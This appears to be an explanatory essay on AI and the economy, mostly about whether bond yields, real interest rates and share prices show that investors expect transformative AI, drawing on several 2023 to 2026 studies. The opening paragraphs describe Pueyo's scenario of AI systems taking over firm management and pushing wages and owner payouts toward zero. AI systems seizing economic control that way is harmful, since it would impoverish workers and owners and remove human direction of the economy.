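Wages, payments to owners and taxes are costs to a firm, but people live on them. Suppose two firms both earn 20 per cent a year on their capital. One pays half of that to its owners and grows by 10 per cent, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent. After thirty years the second is almost fourteen times as large as the first. If AI systems took over management and few laws restrained them, Pueyo expects competition to push wages down to what workers need to survive, or to nothing, and payments to owners towards zero. Governments would still collect taxes, at a level they negotiated with firms, but their main role would be to serve markets. The economy might then consist largely of firms buying from one another in order to grow, with no purpose that people would recognise. Rich people would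 be at risk too, because firms without human owners would outgrow firms that had to pay their owners.

Ford feared the opposite, that investment would stop once people could no longer buy the products. Drexler, unlike Pueyo, sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI systems.

Pueyo's scenario requires payments to owners to fall to almost nothing, but owners have strong reasons to insist on them. Shareholders can replace managers who never pay them, and a firm that reinvests everything still has owners. A weaker version of the argument doesn't require these payments to shrink. Investors already give the most money to the AI companies they expect to grow fastest, and a company that spends an extra three months on testing before each release will usually grow more slowly than one that doesn't.

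## What interest rates say about expected growth

People who expect AI to transform the economy can buy shares in AI companies, but the belief should also affect how much they save. In *AGI and the EMH*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this idea to test whether financial markets expect very advanced AI soon. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know. Halperin said in a podcast interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that the essay grew out of debates with friends in San Francisco, who told him that AI would soon bring enormous prosperity or kill everyone.

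### Rich or dead

People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or who expect everyone to be dead by then, have little reason to save now. If enough people hold either belief, they lend less and borrow more, which raises long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

Both beliefs fit into the Ramsey rule, r = p + a·g, which Hanson used in his investment model. Here r is the real interest rate and g is expected growth. A risk of extinction raises p, because people value the future less if they may not live to see it. With Hanson's values of 3 per cent for p and 1 for a, expected growth of 30 per cent a year implies a real rate of 33 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of extinction every year would add about five percentage points to the rate at any level of growth.

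A 30-year bond pays roughly the average of the yearly rates that investors expect over its life. Suppose everyone is certain that growth will jump from 2 to 30 per cent in twenty years. The yearly rate will then be 5 per cent for the first twenty years and 33 per cent for the last ten, so the bond should pay about 14 per cent.

If growth were certain to jump in ten years' time, the 30-year interest rate would rise by 18.7 percentage points. A 10 per cent chance of that jump raises the rate by only 0.35 points, much less than a tenth of 18.7. This is because a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years loses only about 10 per cent of its price today, and that loss is spread over 30 years of returns. If growth jumps, the bond's owner will be so rich that the payment hardly matters, but otherwise the payment is worth as much as ever. A 10 per cent chance that everyone will be dead before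 the bond pays out has the same effect on the rate.

The table shows how much the 30-year real rate should rise, in percentage points, if growth may jump from 2 to 30 per cent.

| Chance of the jump | Starts in 10 years | Starts in 20 years | Starts in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 18.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |

On 31 March 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75 per cent, according to Halperin. This was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal historical range. He concluded that markets were not predicting an AI-driven industrial revolution "with any strong degree of confidence". The table supports his conclusion, because near-certainty about explosive growth within twenty years would have pushed the rate far higher.

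The rate is much weaker evidence about moderate probabilities. A 50 per cent chance would add about two points, but long-term rates have risen by three to four points since the worst of the pandemic, which Halperin attributes mainly to the fight against inflation. The choice of p matters just as much. With growth of 2 per cent, the rule predicts a real rate of 5 per cent if p is 3 per cent, and 3 per cent if p is 1 per cent. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treats interest rates and asset prices as evidence that investors consider such AI improbable. But raising the chance from 1 to 10 per cent would add only about 0.3 points to the rate on a 30-year bond, too little to detect.

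### Real rates and growth in the data

Several earlier studies found only a weak link between real interest rates and growth, or even a negative one. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which developed the essay, Chow and his co-authors blamed poor measurement, because many of those studies had estimated expected inflation from past inflation. They instead used bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, along with professional forecasts of inflation and growth covering 89 countries over about 30 years.

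Real interest rates rose by about half a point on average for each percentage point that forecasters added to their prediction for ten-year growth, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. At that rate, a jump in expected growth from 2 to 30 per cent would add about 15 points to interest rates instead of 28. But Chow and colleagues left out cases where expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, so their sample includes nothing like a 28-point jump. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

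They then compared real rates in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada with growth over the following ten to twenty years. Over ten years, an extra percentage point on the real rate went with roughly one extra point of yearly growth. This suggests that bond investors have some foresight, but the periods overlap heavily. The British data for 20-year bonds run from 1986 to 2022, which is less than two separate 20-year periods.

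Studies of individuals support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. A threat to everyone might affect people differently.

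### Bond yields when new models appear

Another approach is to look at how interest rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies yields on US government bonds, the yearly return that buyers get if they hold a bond until it matures. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

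1. Measure how yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, and repeat the test with 15 days on each side.
2. Where these periods overlap, use a regression to divide the change between the releases.
3. Repeat the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years, to see how often chance produces an equally large change.
4. Separate the releases after which users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected general AI sooner from those after which they expected it later.

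Yields fell around the releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner, and the other 13 had no clear effect. Under Chow and colleagues' argument, good news about AI should instead raise yields.

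The result is fairly strong for the shorter period. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, chance would produce a result like it about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the longer period. Dropping any single release made little difference, so the result does not depend much on GPT-4, which was released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But thirty falls of 0.1 points would add up to three points, and in March 2026 the 30-year real rate was at its highest in at least twenty years. Either other news pushed rates up, or the falls around releases were partly temporary.

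Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested whether such news explains the rise in the neutral rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Using four daily estimates, they added up the changes in the three-day periods around AI releases and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and US Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Their AI dates follow Andrews and Farboodi's work and a related study, so this is more a check on the method than independent evidence.

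### Why good news might lower yields

In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or consider an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, each release would have had to reduce expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in expected growth would total 1.5 points, most of normal US growth. It is hard to believe that evidence of faster AI progress made investors so pessimistic, and Andrews and Farboodi look at other explanations.

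One reason safe interest rates could stay low despite fast growth is that the people who buy safe bonds are not the people who will get rich. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his model, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. This is possible under the Ramsey rule, because a worker who expects machines to reduce her spending by 2 per cent a year would accept a return of 3 − 2, or 1 per cent, however fast the economy grows. Unless shareholders considered shares too risky, they could borrow from her at that rate to buy more, which would push the rate back up. In Maresca's model, they demand a return on shares over 20 percentage points higher than on safe bonds, up from 6 points before.

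Ricardo Caballero's explanation is that AI could lower yields by making shareholders richer, even if everyone expected to consume more. Wealthy people save a larger part of their income, so shareholders would have more money to put into bonds and other assets. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest instead that faster growth would help the US government repay its debts, making its bonds safer. In that case, the price of insurance against a US default should fall when a promising model appears, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of that kind.

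Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after they released open ones, which anyone can download. This fits Maresca's explanation quite well, since open models might spread the gains more widely and lead more bond buyers to expect higher incomes. But the explanation is hard to separate from Caballero's, because in both, AI news makes shareholders richer. If either is right, interest rates can be low even when investors expect very fast growth.

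### Betting on the singularity

Chow and colleagues concluded from low rates in 2023 that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong and people who knew better could profit, for example by betting that real rates would rise.

Suppose a bond will pay $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. At a real interest rate of 2.75 per cent, it costs about $44. If the rate rises to 5.75 per cent soon afterwards, the price falls to about $19, and a trader who borrowed the bond and sold it at $44 can buy it back and make about $25. But the trader profits only if other investors change their minds. Until then she has to pay the bond's owner its return, and a fund manager who loses money on such a bet for ten years will probably be fired. If other investors are convinced only when everyone is about to become rich or die, the profit comes too late to be worth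 much.

Borrowing to spend doesn't have this problem, because someone certain to be rich or dead within twenty years gains from a 30-year loan at 2.75 per cent even if no one else ever agrees. But few people can borrow large sums for decades at the government's rate, and most lenders want repayments to start straight away.

People who believe a transformation is near may also control too little money to affect bond prices. If investors with 5 per cent of the money in bonds sold everything, others who expected normal growth would buy the bonds at a small discount. Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are committing tens of billions of dollars and their careers to this belief. They mostly put the money into AI companies, which would pay far more than a bet against bonds if they were right and could still spend their winnings. Low real rates therefore show what typical bond investors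 think, which may differ from the views of the best-informed people.

Rates can also rise for reasons that have little to do with an intelligence explosion. A columnist for Reuters cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on AI infrastructure will reach $7.6 trillion over five years, equal to about 5 per cent of US output each year. Halperin thinks borrowing by companies such as Meta, which issued bonds worth about $27 billion, is probably raising rates already, but the companies would also borrow for an ordinary boom. Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, expects AI to hold down inflation, which could let the Fed keep rates lower.

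Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only gave people more of what they already have, an extra dollar would soon matter less to them. But AI might also create new goods that people would have good reason to save for, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this exception and another for people who care only about being richer than their neighbours, but neither applies to the risk of extinction.

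### Share prices

Record share prices aren't necessarily a better sign than interest rates of what investors expect from AI, because faster growth raises future dividends but also raises the interest rate investors use to value them. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, a share is worth roughly its yearly dividend divided by (r − g), where r is that interest rate and g is the growth rate.

| Value of a | Price at 2% growth | Price at 30% growth |
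|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 times the dividend | 33 times the dividend |
| 2 | 20 times the dividend | 3 times the dividend |

With a at 0.5, growth of only 5 per cent would raise the price from 50 to 200 times the dividend. Economists disagree about the value of a, so they can't say whether a coming explosion should raise or lower share prices in general. An AI company's shares could do well in either case if it took a growing part of the economy's profits. But a government might seize those profits, they might go to a company whose shares the public can't buy, or there might be an extinction, which would make every share worthless.

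Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to model releases in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or in the shares of the chip maker Nvidia. Bond yields did move, which suggests that investors learned something from the releases. High valuations of AI companies show that investors expect large profits, but those profits could come from taking business from other firms while the economy grows at its usual rate.

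Even an accurate forecast of economic growth would not show whether an intelligence explosion was coming. If AI made AI research ten times as fast but physical work held back the rest of the economy, growth might rise only from 2 to 5 per cent. The real interest rate would then rise by three percentage points under the Ramsey rule, or by about one and a half using Chow and colleagues' average estimate. Halperin thinks growth of 5 per cent would be astounding but hard to detect from interest rates. An intelligence explosion could therefore go undetected in bond markets, although real rates would probably rise sharply if investors became nearly certain that explosive economic growth was less than twenty years away.
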